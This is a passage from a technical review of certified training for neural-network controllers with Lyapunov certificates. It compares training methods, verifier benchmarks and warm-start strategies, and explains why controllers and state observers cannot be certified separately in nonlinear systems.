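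After the first 100 training steps, the algorithm also ends each pass through the data by halving every box whose bound is still positive. For each box, it tries a cut along each dimension, adds up the loss on the two halves, and keeps the cut with the lowest total. Suppose the box in the example had a second coordinate that g ignores, with a = 10. Cutting along that coordinate would leave two boxes with a bound of 6.17 each, for a total loss of 12.33. Cutting along x would give bounds of 2.83 and −0.5. A negative bound adds nothing to the loss, so the total would be 2.83 and the algorithm would cut along x.

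This puts small boxes only where the bounds need them. The quadrotor's training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million. Halving every side of every starting box twice would have produced 190 million. A box that has passed can fail after the networks are updated, and the algorithm then splits it too.

The last step is an ordinary proof with α,β-CROWN, so the certificate does not depend on whether training worked as intended. By default, the verifier starts from the whole region and splits it as needed. Shi and colleagues modified it to start from the final training boxes instead. These boxes cover the whole region, so proving the condition on each of them proves it everywhere in the region. The verifier only has to split the boxes where the condition is not yet proved.

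### Results with full state measurements

The baseline in the table is Yang and colleagues' method, except on the cartpole, where it is a model from Wu and colleagues. The shares are calculated from the box sizes that Shi and colleagues list.

| System | Baseline region | New region | Share of the box | Baseline verification | New, from the whole box | New, from the training boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
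| Pendulum, large torque limit | 239 | 505 | 88% | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Pendulum, small torque limit | 187 | 458 | 79% | 25 s | 12.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 18.3 | 20.8 | 58% | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 10.5 | 14.0 | 39% | 34 s | 17.2 s | 3.6 s |
| Cartpole | 0.037 | 1.35 | 8.4% | 2.2 min | 68 s | 2.7 s |
| PVTOL aircraft | – | 46.95 | 0.9% | – | 109 s | 16 s |
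| Planar quadrotor | 3.29 | 54.39 | 1.0% | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s |

The quadrotor's region is 16 times larger by volume, or about 60 percent wider in each direction. The two regions' shares of the box can't be compared directly, because the box that Shi and colleagues list has about twice the volume of the one on which Yang and colleagues' 0.12 percent is based. The older region would fill only 0.06 percent of the larger box. The new region fills one percent of it, well short of the 10 percent target, so the region term was presumably still acting to enlarge the region when training stopped.

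The aircraft result replaces Wu and colleagues' faulty certificate. Shi and colleagues verified the condition over the full box in 16 seconds.

On the quadrotor, the verifier took 144 seconds when it started from the whole box, 27 times faster than the baseline. Loading the training boxes made it another three times faster, so most of the time saved did not come from reusing them. Loading them mattered more on the cartpole, where it cut the time from 68 seconds to 2.7.

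Some of the remaining gain may have other causes. The 1.1 hours is Yang and colleagues' published figure, and Shi and colleagues do not report repeating that check on their own hardware with their version of the verifier. They also changed the region term together with the training on bounds, and their experiments do not show how much each contributed to the larger regions.

| System | Training time | Boxes at the start | Boxes at the end | Share verified without further splitting | Boxes the verifier then examined |
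|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque limit | 1.7 min | 58,080 | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 12 |
| Pendulum, small torque limit | 11.0 min | 58,080 | 2.3 million | 99.91% | 14,196 |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 3.3 min | 40,400 | 596,100 | 98.4% | 60,079 |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 14.9 min | 40,400 | 1.3 million | 99.6% | 78,144 |
| Cartpole | 48.7 min | 12,480 | 3.8 million | 99.95% | 17,940 |
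| PVTOL aircraft | 1 h | 46,336 | 19 million | 95.6% | 41 million |
| Planar quadrotor | 1.5 h | 46,336 | 29 million | 95.6% | 154 million |

Tighter input limits make the problem harder. The pendulum with the small torque limit ended with 33 times as many boxes as the one with the large limit, though the region of interest was the same.

On the quadrotor, about 1.3 million boxes still failed at the end of training, and the verifier examined roughly 120 smaller boxes for each of them. This took only 49 seconds because the verifier processes about three million boxes per second.

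Certified training moves much of the work from verification into training. For the quadrotor, the larger region took 1.51 hours in total, compared with 1.24 hours for Yang and colleagues, though the total fell for a quadrotor with only partial measurements. Fast verification is still useful, for example when an engineer has to recheck a controller after a small change to the plant model.

The models are still small. The controllers have eight units per hidden layer, and V is a network only for the pendulum and path tracking and quadratic for the other systems. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that verification can still fail after training, and they suggest training for longer when it does. They also acknowledge that their method may not handle systems with many dimensions. Splitting the ranges of units inside the network, as well as those of the state coordinates, might help with larger systems.

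### Weight penalties and structured certificates

Designers can also make verification easier without computing bounds during training, for example by penalizing large weights, as Yang and colleagues did with an L1 penalty. In the example with two cancelling units, this penalty would also shrink a, but it would keep doing so below 0.75, where the box already passes, and it would shrink weights that the controller needs. Yang and colleagues' quadrotor was still slow to verify with the penalty, and Shi and colleagues' loss doesn't include it.

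Another way is to restrict the form of V. If V is positive by construction, only the decrease condition is left to prove, and some forms also limit how steep V can be. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six forms on the pendulum and path tracking, training each with a neural controller pretrained to imitate an LQR. They trained on sampled states and counterexamples, not on bounds, and used the cell-by-cell check described earlier for verification.

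The simplest form of V is a plain ReLU network minus its value at the target. This V can be negative, so the verifier has to check its sign too. A second form clips the network's output at zero and adds a small multiple of the sum of absolute coordinates, which makes V positive by construction. Two more forms add either absolute coordinates or squared distance to a network that is convex in its input, meaning that the line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

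The fifth form, a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network (PLNet), is half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where G is a network with guaranteed limits on how much it can stretch or shrink distances. If G multiplies every distance by at least μ and at most ν, then

(μ²/2)‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x‖².

These limits also control the shape of the certified region. The set where V < c contains the ball of radius √(2c)/ν and lies inside the ball of radius √(2c)/μ. The main comparison uses μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, so the set can reach at most four times as far in one direction as in another. This rules out very thin regions, which touch the side of the box while they are still small.

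The sixth form is a fixed quadratic function, with training only for the controller. The neural forms have between 321 and 342 parameters each.

After each successful proof, Ledesma Martin and Pauli tried to enlarge the certified region without retraining. They verified the decrease condition on successive rings around the original box until a ring failed, and then chose a larger sublevel set. The table shows the region before and after this expansion, and all values are averages over five runs. The times include only the verification of the rings.

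| Form of V | Pendulum region | Ring verification | Path-tracking region | Ring verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 40 → 194 | 115 s | 9.8 → 16.0 | 15 s |
| Clipped network plus absolute coordinates | 25 → 112 | 88 s | 7.4 → 8.6 | 10 s |
| Convex network plus absolute coordinates | 50 → 256 | 109 s | 8.7 → 13.0 | 14 s |
| Convex network plus squared distance | 34 → 212 | 135 s | 9.3 → 16.2 | 16 s |
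| PLNet | 132 → 821 | 137 s | 13.6 → 24.2 | 22 s |
| Fixed quadratic | 60 → 324 | 120 s | 12.1 → 55.8 | 35 s |

A form of V that passes more rings also takes longer to check on them, so a longer time does not necessarily mean that V is harder to verify. Joint training time, which includes the proofs on the original box, is more informative. On the pendulum, the PLNet took 57 seconds and passed at the first attempt in every run. The plain network took 93 seconds and more than five attempts on average. One of the five runs with the convex network plus squared distance produced no proof within the 15-minute limit.

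The PLNet and the quadratic certified the largest regions on the original boxes, and they are the forms whose values stay between two multiples of the squared distance. Positivity by construction does not explain their larger regions, since the clipped network has it too and certified smaller regions on average than the plain network, though results varied widely between runs. On path tracking, the fixed quadratic overtook the PLNet after expansion.

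Ledesma Martin and Pauli also varied ν with μ fixed at 0.5, using one run for each value. On the pendulum, the region before expansion shrank steadily from 262 at ν = 1 to 64 at ν = 16. Path tracking showed no steady trend, although ν = 1 again gave the largest region. Joint training on path tracking took 45 to 50 seconds for every ν up to 8, but 867 seconds at ν = 16. They warn that very tight limits may leave V too inflexible to fit the system.

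These regions are hard to compare with those of Shi and colleagues, even though the pendulum, torque limit and original box are essentially the same. The PLNet's 132 is much smaller than 505, partly because Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the earlier, stricter condition. With the expanded box, its average is 821, more than the original box's entire area of 576. The size of the checked box therefore matters as much as the quality of V. These areas also overstate the practical difference, because even the original box includes angles up to 12 radians, almost two full turns from upright, and so counts the same physical positions several times.

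The two approaches are compatible in principle. A PLNet limits the steepness of V but not of the controller, and the certified bounds depend on both. Neither group tried combining the approaches, and Shi and colleagues kept the forms of V that Yang and colleagues had used.

### The benchmark in the verification competitions

Models from certified training are now also used to test verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the controller and V in the competitions' stability benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, were trained with Shi and colleagues' method. The network that combines them with the quadrotor model has six inputs and only 275 parameters. *VNN-COMP 2026* lists 80 problems in the benchmark with a total time limit of 0.6 hours, or 27 seconds each.

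More teams now attempt the benchmark. In 2025 it was in the extended track, which is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants vote to include. Only two of the seven ranked tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, entered every benchmark in that track. In 2026 the benchmark moved to the regular track, and eight of the thirteen ranked tools entered it.

α,β-CROWN won the regular track in both years. In 2026 it scored 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 across 24 benchmarks. Since no benchmark is worth more than 100 points, it must have scored at least 44 on LSNC-ReLU, relative to the best tool there. Second place, with 2,279 points, went to Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

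Overall scores are a weak measure of how well a verifier handles Lyapunov problems, because most of the other benchmarks concern tasks such as image classification. The developers of α,β-CROWN also proposed LSNC-ReLU, whose model was trained on the kind of bounds their verifier computes. The benchmark may therefore be easier for verifiers that use bound propagation than for others. For the 2025 competition, the same team added a technique that discards parts of a box once they are settled and tightens the bounds on what remains. They report that it cut running time on neural Lyapunov problems by more than half.

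The competitions also test whether verifiers give correct answers, which matters because a faulty verifier can approve an invalid certificate. A verifier loses 150 points for each wrong answer and earns 10 for each correct one. In the 2026 regular track, the organizers counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. The organizers eventually want to require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

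## Where joint training starts

Certified training can still fail, depending on how a run begins. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran Shi and colleagues' method with five random seeds per system. The method succeeded in one of five runs on the cartpole and two of five on the pendulum with the small torque limit.

Joint training often starts from a controller that already works, a precaution called a warm start. This approach falls between the two approaches to certification because training then changes the controller only where the proof fails. In the extreme case, the controller may not change at all. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) uses the same learner-verifier loop for joint training and for certifying a given policy. When the policy is given, the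 loop skips policy initialization and trains only the certificate.

### Why random starts fail

Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from random parameters often fails to converge, because a random controller may make the closed loop unstable. No Lyapunov function exists for an unstable loop, so retraining the candidate function V on one counterexample only moves the violation elsewhere. Li and colleagues observe that counterexamples then accumulate faster than training can remove them.

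V can also become useless before the controller improves. For the plant x' = 2x + u with u = −kx and V = px², one step from x = 1 changes V by p((2 − k)² − 1). A positive change violates the decrease condition. Training can reduce the violation by raising k, which stabilizes the plant, or by lowering p, which only flattens V. The table shows gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, starting from p = 1.

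| Starting k | Growth of the state per step | Parameters trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | p and k | p is negative after 2 steps, and the loop is still unstable |
| −1 | 3 | k only | Stable after 5 steps |
| 0 | 2 | p and k | Stable after 6 steps |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | p and k | Nothing to correct |

The first run still fails with smaller steps. Making V positive by construction would keep p from becoming negative, but p could still approach zero. Because the gradient for k is proportional to p, a nearly flat V would give the controller almost no gradient to learn from. The table also shows that this failure can be avoided by starting with a better controller or by keeping V in a sensible shape while the controller improves.

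### Starting from LQR or from a quadratic V

Ledesma Martin and Pauli use both remedies, in three phases adapted from Wu and colleagues. First, they train the neural controller to reproduce the LQR's input at sampled states. Then they hold the controller fixed and train V on the Lyapunov conditions, running a gradient search for new violations every ten passes. Only the third phase changes both networks.

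The second phase protects the controller, since gradients from an untrained V could spoil a policy that works. After that, nothing in the loss keeps the controller close to the LQR. The loss is zero at states where V already falls by the required margin, but corrections for other states can still change the controller's output at these states. By contrast, Dawson and colleagues use a quadratic program to find the input closest to a nominal one.

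*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* pre-trains only V, to match a multiple of the squared distance from the target. The controller starts untrained, though its design makes its output correct at the target. One of the two examples is the Lorenz system, a three-state model known for chaotic motion, with an input added to its second equation. The method identifies the system from 300 samples, trains both networks, and uses dReal to prove the conditions on the part of a cube outside a ball of radius 0.1.

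This system is an easy test of the starting point, because squared distance is already a control Lyapunov function for it. With u = −38x1, the squared distance changes at the rate −20x1² − 2x2² − (16/3)x3², which is negative at every state except the target. After pre-training, V therefore needs no further change, and only the controller has to be trained. The iron-ball example has a limited voltage and is less simple, but V is pre-trained there too, so neither example shows how training would have gone without pre-training.

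Near the target, both examples switch to a quadratic V based on the linearized closed loop. For the iron ball, this local analysis covers a radius of 0.062 in scaled coordinates, which includes the excluded region of radius 0.04. However, the bound on the system's curvature comes from the largest value at sampled states, so this last step is not a full proof.

### Starting from a trained policy

A policy from reinforcement learning or imitation that performs well but has no certificate is a natural starting point. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) repeatedly updates such a policy to satisfy a safety certificate. Its algorithm first changes the policy to earn more reward, which puts the safety guarantee at risk. To restore the guarantee, it then searches for the state that most violates the current certificate and adjusts the policy to reduce that violation.

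*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) replaces the original policy with a decision tree whose leaves are linear controllers, then finds a Lyapunov function for the leaf that controls the system near the target. The guarantee covers only the states where that leaf applies, so it may leave out much of what the original policy could do.

One can also certify a policy that is already trained. Long and colleagues build the certificate from the policy's value function and a second network that corrects that function. The policy stays fixed, so its performance does not change.

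If retraining changes the policy, a successful proof gives little information about whether it still performs as well. For x' = 2x + u, V = x² certifies u = −kx for every k between 1 and 3. An expert policy with k = 1.5 brings the state within 1 percent of its starting distance in 7 steps, but a retrained policy with k = 1.05 needs 90. To detect this loss, a study must report the distance between the two policies, or their costs from the same starting states, along with the certified region. Few studies report these, and comparisons of joint training methods usually give region size and computing time instead.

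### Enlarging the region of an existing controller

*Neural Lyapunov Redesign* (Mehrjou, Ghavamzadeh and Schölkopf, 2020) starts from a clipped LQR controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function V, then alternates between two steps. The first step fixes the controller and enlarges V's region much as Richards and colleagues did, using trajectories that start in a ring around the region. The second step fixes V and changes the controller so that trajectories from the ring and from inside the region end at lower values of V. Including states from inside discourages the new controller from losing parts of the region already found.

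In their theory, a sufficiently small change in the policy changes the region of attraction by as little as desired, under technical conditions on the equilibria and the region's boundary. They therefore restrict how far the parameters move in each round. An engineer could in principle keep using the system between rounds, which is not possible with methods that produce a usable controller only once their search finishes.

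The length of the simulated trajectories also affects training. If they are long enough to settle at the target, V is almost flat where they end and the controller receives little gradient. If the controller is unstable, long trajectories may diverge instead.

On a pendulum, the region reached 35.68 percent of the test domain after seven controller updates. It reached 27.50 percent with Richards and colleagues' original method of training V, so the difference reflects a better estimate of the region, not the benefit of changing the controller. Mehrjou and colleagues trained only two controller parameters, the upper and lower limits at which the LQR's output is clipped. Training loosened both, so much of the growth came from allowing more torque, which a real motor may not be able to supply. In a second experiment, the clipping points stayed fixed, but training could change how steeply the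 input kept growing beyond them. The region then reached 24.86 percent, compared with 22.11 percent with the original method.

### Zubov's theorem as a guide for a random start

Li and colleagues wanted to avoid starting from a tuned LQR or reinforcement learning controller. Their continuous-time method starts from random parameters, and its first stage produces the working controller that counterexample-guided training needs.

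The first stage relies on Zubov's theorem. Let f(x) be the closed loop's velocity, and let W be a differentiable function on a set A around the target. Suppose that

- W is 0 at the target and strictly between 0 and 1 elsewhere in A;
- W approaches 1 at the boundary of A and as the state goes to infinity;
- ∇W · f = −Ψ(x)(1 − W) throughout A, where Ψ is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere.

Then A is exactly the region of attraction. An ordinary Lyapunov function guarantees only some part of it.

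The system dx/dt = −x + x³, for example, converges to 0 if and only if it starts between −1 and 1. The function W = x²/(2 − x²) meets Zubov's conditions with Ψ = x²(1 + W), and it reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1. V = x² also decreases along trajectories between −1 and 1, but a learner would have to test the decrease condition to find where the region ends.

One general solution is W(x) = tanh(a∫‖x(t)‖^p dt), where a and p are positive constants and the integral runs over the whole trajectory starting at x. This is an undiscounted value function that tanh keeps below 1. Training V to match W also avoids the collapse in the earlier example, because a flat V would be far from W.

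Training needs states on both sides of the region's boundary. Using only outside states can shrink the region toward the target, and inside states provide no signal to enlarge it. Random sampling rarely gives a useful mix in higher dimensions. On the cartpole, even the final region fills less than 1 percent of the box. Li and colleagues therefore use gradient steps to move one batch of states to where V is below a threshold c close to 1, and another to where V is as close to 1 as possible.

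Training starts on a small box of states. At intervals, the algorithm simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and enlarges the box to contain every state visited by those that converge. It then widens the box by another factor, which helps when trajectories move straight to the target. For the pendulum with the small torque limit, the box initially covered angles up to 1 radian and speeds up to 2 radians per second. By the end of training, these limits had grown to 27.6 and 69.6.

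**Actor and critic.** Simulating every trajectory until it settles would be slow. The method instead uses the relation

W(x) = tanh(a∫₀ᵀ‖x(t)‖^p dt + tanh⁻¹ W(x(T))),

which needs only a short simulation up to time T and the current estimate of W at its end. Values of T as short as 0.01 seconds helped. The critic, V, learns from this relation and from Zubov's equation while the controller stays fixed. The actor, which is the controller, learns to make V fall faster while V's gradient stays fixed. A further term pushes V toward 1 on the boundary of a box twice as large, which discourages the early controller from driving trajectories far away.

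By the end of the first stage, almost all trajectories from the estimated region converge, but V may still rise at some states. A second stage finds these counterexamples by gradient search and trains both networks to remove the violations. It also penalizes changes in V at the target and on the boundary of the box, so that corrections do not undo the shape found in the first stage.

The controller's design also guarantees that its output at the target is the input needed to keep the system there. Li and colleagues found that two earlier continuous-time methods got this wrong. Chang and colleagues' released code outputs zero at the target in the path-following task, where the required input is nonzero. A 2024 actor-critic method by Wang and Fazlyab outputs 0.37 at the target of a system that needs zero, so the target is not an equilibrium.

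### How much the two stages achieved

Li and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time on the cartpole and the planar quadrotor. The results were the same for both systems.

| Training | Simulated trajectories converge | A gradient search finds no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, random sampling | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% |
| Counterexample stage only, growing box | 0% | 0% |
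| Both stages, Zubov sampling | 100% | 100% |

The first stage produces a working controller, and the second fits the Lyapunov function V to it closely enough to make a proof possible. Training on counterexamples alone never produced a working controller from a random initialization.

Li and colleagues claim regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than the baselines'. The next table compares their averages with the best baseline for each system.

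| System | States | Best baseline | Two-stage region | Ratio | Strongest check of the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | Proof |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | Proof |
| Pendulum, small torque limit | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | 3.8 | Proof |
| Pendulum, large torque limit | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | Proof |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | 5.0 | Proof |
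| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 24.1 | 122 | 5.1 | Proof |
| Cartpole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | Proof |
| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | 383 | Gradient search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.64 million | 149,000 | Gradient search |

The largest proven gain is therefore 330, on the cartpole. The figure of 150,000 compares an unproven region with one that Shi and colleagues' method can prove. On a 12-state quadrotor, no baseline produced a region. The gradient search still found violations there, and the evidence is more than a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved that trajectories cannot leave the set where V ≤ 0.2. The proof took 58 hours, even though it required checking only a very thin band of states.

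Their verifier is α,β-CROWN with tighter bounds for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid units. When it finds a counterexample near the edge of the certified band of V, it moves the edge and continues. The boxes already verified remain valid because the new condition covers fewer states, so the verifier doesn't have to restart for each threshold. They claim a speed-up over dReal of 40 to 10,000 times. The published times give ratios from about 30 on path tracking to 10,000 on the Van der Pol oscillator, all on two-state systems. On the cartpole, dReal returned no answer, while α,β-CROWN took 21 hours.

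V is the output of a sigmoid unit, which is never exactly zero, so V cannot meet the usual condition of being zero at the target. The proofs therefore show only that trajectories enter a small sublevel set around the target and stay there. For the systems with proofs, this set takes up less than 0.1 percent of the region.

For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues report an excluded volume of zero because none of 50 million random samples fell in the excluded set. But the final box has a volume of about 4.2 billion, or about 85 per sample, so the excluded set could be as large as Shi and colleagues' entire certified region and still contain no sample.

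### Pre-training both networks on short trajectories

In *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic*, Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues also start both networks from random parameters, but they aim to save time. Their baseline, like Dai and colleagues' descent on the worst violation, runs a mixed-integer solver at every training step. They first train on simulated trajectories of 1 to 15 steps, then use the result as the starting point for the same solver loop.

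The first stage scores each trajectory between 0 and 1 by how much V falls along it. A trajectory that meets the target rate scores 0.9, and one along which V does not fall scores at most 0.01, so flattening V cannot produce a good score. The method combines the scores with an average that stays close to the lowest one, so one bad trajectory can keep the total low even if most others are good. For scores of 0.9 and 0.01, this average is 0.014, whereas the ordinary mean is 0.455. Other scores reward fast convergence and, on the pendulum, low control effort.

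| System | Solver loop alone | With pre-training | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 33 min 56 s | 1 min 48 s | 18.9 |
| Path-following unicycle | 4 min 1 s | 15 s | 16 |

These times are averages over five runs and include the final proof. The comparison isolates the effect of the starting point unusually well because the second stage is identical in both columns. The solver loop also succeeded from a random start, without pre-training, but took longer. The systems are small, with at most seven hidden units in the controller, and the proofs apply to ReLU models of the plants. Abdelgawad and colleagues also adjusted the scoring thresholds by hand for each system, so the method replaces some tuning of the initial controller with tuning of the objective.

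### Whether a warm start limits the final region

A warm start could confine training to controllers similar to the first one. Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods mostly refine a controller and certificate that already work, and therefore certify conservative regions. Their results don't show whether the warm start is responsible, because they changed the training box as well as the start. Shi and colleagues' box for the planar quadrotor has a volume of a few thousand, so even a certified region that filled it would be more than a thousand times smaller than the two-stage method's region, whatever the start. A direct test would run the two-stage method with its growing box once from random parameters and once from an LQR clone. The ablations do not include the second run.

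Small changes can add up over many rounds, as they did in *Neural Lyapunov Redesign*. In some systems, the initial controller may leave little room for improvement. For the discrete-time system x' = 2x + u with u between −1 and 1, the clipped controller u = −1.5x already converges from every state that any controller can bring to the target.

The limit is likely to matter more when success from farther away requires a different kind of motion. For example, an LQR designed to balance a pendulum provides no way to swing it up with a weak motor. From a low starting position, small changes to its gains may all fail within the simulated time, leaving training with no useful direction for improvement. A policy that already swings the pendulum up would be a better starting point, although harder to certify. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes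 a related difficulty on real robots. Many provably safe methods need a safe policy or a certified region before learning begins, and the review identifies safe exploration without either one as a critical gap.

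## Why a controller and an observer cannot be certified separately

Most of the controllers described so far use measurements of the whole state, but real systems often lack the sensors to provide them. A camera, for example, may show where a drone is but not how fast it is moving. Engineers call control from such partial measurements output feedback. The usual design adds an observer, a dynamical system that estimates the full state from the measurements, and the controller uses this estimate instead of the true state.

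In a nonlinear system, combining a controller and an observer can be unstable even if the controller works with the true state and the observer's estimate converges to the true state. Proving these two properties separately is enough to show stability when the system is linear.

### The linear separation principle

Let the plant be dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with sensors that measure Cx. The controller applies u = −Kx̂, where x̂ is the estimate. The observer simulates the plant and corrects the simulation by comparing predicted and actual measurements:

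dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(Cx − Cx̂).

Written in terms of the state x and the estimation error e = x − x̂, the closed loop is

dx/dt = (A − BK)x + BKe

de/dt = (A − LC)e.

The second equation does not contain x, so the matrix of the whole system is block upper triangular, with A − BK and A − LC on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues are therefore those of A − BK, which the controller would produce with exact measurements, and those of A − LC, which belong to the observer. If each part is stable, so is the whole system, a result called the separation principle.

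Khalil and Praly (2013), in *High-gain observers in nonlinear feedback control*, give the example of a plant whose position x1 and velocity x2 obey dx1/dt = x2 and dx2/dt = u. Only the position is measured, so the controller u = −2x̂1 − 2x̂2 uses an observer's estimates x̂1 and x̂2. The closed loop has eigenvalues −1 ± i from the controller and −1/ε and −2/ε from the observer, where a smaller ε makes the observer faster, so it is stable for every ε > 0.

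If a quadratic V certifies the controller and a quadratic W certifies the observer, then V + cW certifies the pair once c is large enough, because the term that couples them is at most a constant times |x||e|, where x is the state and e is the estimation error.

### An error that vanishes too late

Consider the nonlinear plant dx/dt = −x + x²(w + u), where w is an unknown constant. A noisy sensor measures w, and a filter smooths its readings into an estimate ŵ that obeys dŵ/dt = k(w − ŵ) when the noise is zero. The controller cancels the unknown term with u = −ŵ. With e = w − ŵ, the closed loop is

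dx/dt = −x + x²e and de/dt = −ke.

If e = 0, x converges to zero from every starting state, and V = x² certifies this. The error also converges to zero from every starting value, with e² as its certificate. To see what the two do together, let y = 1/x. Then dy/dt = −(dx/dt)/x² = y − e. Substituting e = e(0)exp(−kt) and solving gives

y(t) = (1/x(0) − e(0)/(1 + k)) exp(t) + (e(0)/(1 + k)) exp(−kt).

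Suppose x(0) and e(0) are positive. If x(0)e(0) is less than 1 + k, the first coefficient is positive, so y grows without limit and x converges to zero. If x(0)e(0) exceeds 1 + k, the coefficient is negative and y reaches zero at the time

T = ln[x(0)e(0) / (x(0)e(0) − 1 − k)] / (1 + k).

The state x becomes infinite at time T. For k = 1 and x(0) = e(0) = 2, T is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. The error would eventually vanish, but by time T it has fallen only from 2 to 1.41, which is too slow to keep x finite.

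The square in x²e makes this failure especially abrupt, but systems with slower-growing dynamics can fail too. Teel and Hespanha construct systems, in both continuous and discrete time, whose equations grow at most linearly and whose target is globally exponentially stable, but which can be driven to infinity by adding an arbitrarily small, exponentially decaying disturbance.

### What a faster observer buys and what peaking takes back

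Raising k raises the threshold 1 + k, so for any bounded set of starting states and errors, a fast enough observer prevents the escape. This assumes that speeding up the observer leaves the initial error unchanged. But in many observers, a higher gain also amplifies the error at first, an effect called peaking.

If the error starts at ke(0) instead of e(0), x escapes when x(0)e(0) exceeds (1 + k)/k = 1 + 1/k, which falls towards 1 as k grows. The error lasts about 1/k as long but is k times as large, so its integral over time is always e(0). Over a very short time, the error lowers y by about this amount, so y reaches zero if it began below e(0). The table shows the outcome for x(0) = e(0) = 2.

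| Observer rate k | Error starts at 2 | Error starts at 2k | Error starts at 2k but is clipped at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes at 0.35 | Escapes at 0.35 | Escapes at 0.35 |
| 3 | Grows forever as 2exp(3t) | Escapes at 0.10 | Escapes at 0.13 |
| 10 | Converges | Escapes at 0.029 | Escapes at 0.13 |
| 100 | Converges | Escapes at 0.0029 | Converges |

Khalil and Praly's linear example shows where the amplification comes from. The plant starts at rest at position 1, while the observer's position and velocity estimates start at zero. The observer corrects the position error almost instantly, which makes its velocity estimate briefly peak near 1/(2ε). With ε = 0.01, the estimate reaches about 50, and the controller responds with an input of about −100. As ε shrinks, this input becomes shorter and stronger, but it still changes the velocity by about −2. With exact measurements, the velocity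 would never go below −0.65. The separation principle guarantees that the loop is stable, but a faster observer does not bring the loop's motion any closer to its motion with exact measurements.

The remedy is to limit the input. Khalil and Praly clip it at ±4, which is larger than any input the controller would produce from exact measurements in the region they consider. The wrong input then has a fixed maximum size and lasts for a time that shrinks with ε, so its effect disappears as the observer gets faster. Clipping works the same way in the last column of the table, where it succeeds at k = 100 but not at k = 10.

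Clipping the input leaves the peak in the estimate, and *Safety Verification of Output Feedback Controllers for Nonlinear Systems* (2016) describes clipping as a partial remedy. Other designs modify the observer. Astolfi, Marconi and colleagues (2018) put saturations inside it to prevent the peak. *Output Feedback Control for Stabilizable and Incompletely Observable Nonlinear Systems* eliminates the peak by projecting the observer's state, so the input needs no clipping.

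### What the nonlinear theorems guarantee

One might hope that some cleverer output-feedback design always works from every starting state, at least when the measurements determine the state and a full-state controller exists. Mazenc, Praly and Dayawansa (1994), in *Global stabilization by output feedback*, ruled this out with three systems. In each, n is any integer above 2:

- dz/dt = zⁿ + x and dx/dt = z + u, with x measured;
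- dz/dt = −z + zⁿx and dx/dt = z + u, with x measured;
- dx1/dt = x2 and dx2/dt = x2ⁿ + u, with x1 measured.

All three systems are completely observable, meaning that for any smooth input the output determines the starting state. A controller that measures the full state can stabilize each system globally, but no continuous output-feedback controller with a finite number of internal states can.

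The obstruction is that a hidden state can escape to infinity while the measurement stays bounded. In the third system with n = 3, no input and x2(0) = 1, the velocity is x2 = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = 0.5, while the measured position moves by only 1. A continuous controller computes its input from the measurement and its own internal state, so the input stays bounded as long as both are bounded. Mazenc and colleagues show that if x2 starts high enough, it escapes to infinity before either the measurement or the controller's state has moved far.

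When n = 2, the position also goes to infinity, so the sensor detects the escape. Mazenc and colleagues give an explicit controller that stabilizes this version globally. When the system is written using v = x2 exp(−x1), the closed loop is a stable linear system multiplied by the positive factor exp(x1), which changes only the system's speed along its path.

Their proof depends on starting states that are arbitrarily far away. Teel and Praly (1994), in *Global stabilizability and observability imply semi-global stabilizability by output feedback*, show that bounded sets of starting states are manageable. Their theorem covers smooth continuous-time plants with one input and one output, under two assumptions:

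- some smooth full-state controller makes the target globally asymptotically stable;
- the plant is completely uniformly observable, so that a single smooth function recovers the state from finitely many time derivatives of the output and input, whatever the input is.

Then, for every closed and bounded set of starting states, there is an output-feedback controller whose region of attraction contains that set. The result is called semiglobal because the controller may depend on the set. It applies to the third counterexample, where the hidden velocity is the derivative of the measured position.

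The proof uses a Lyapunov function V for the full-state design, scaled so that the starting states satisfy V ≤ c. The controller clips the state estimates at the largest size the state can have while V ≤ c + 1. A fast enough observer becomes accurate before V can rise from c to c + 1, and from then on the controller works almost as it would with exact measurements. Teel and Praly say the practical interest of their controller is unclear because it uses a high-gain observer.

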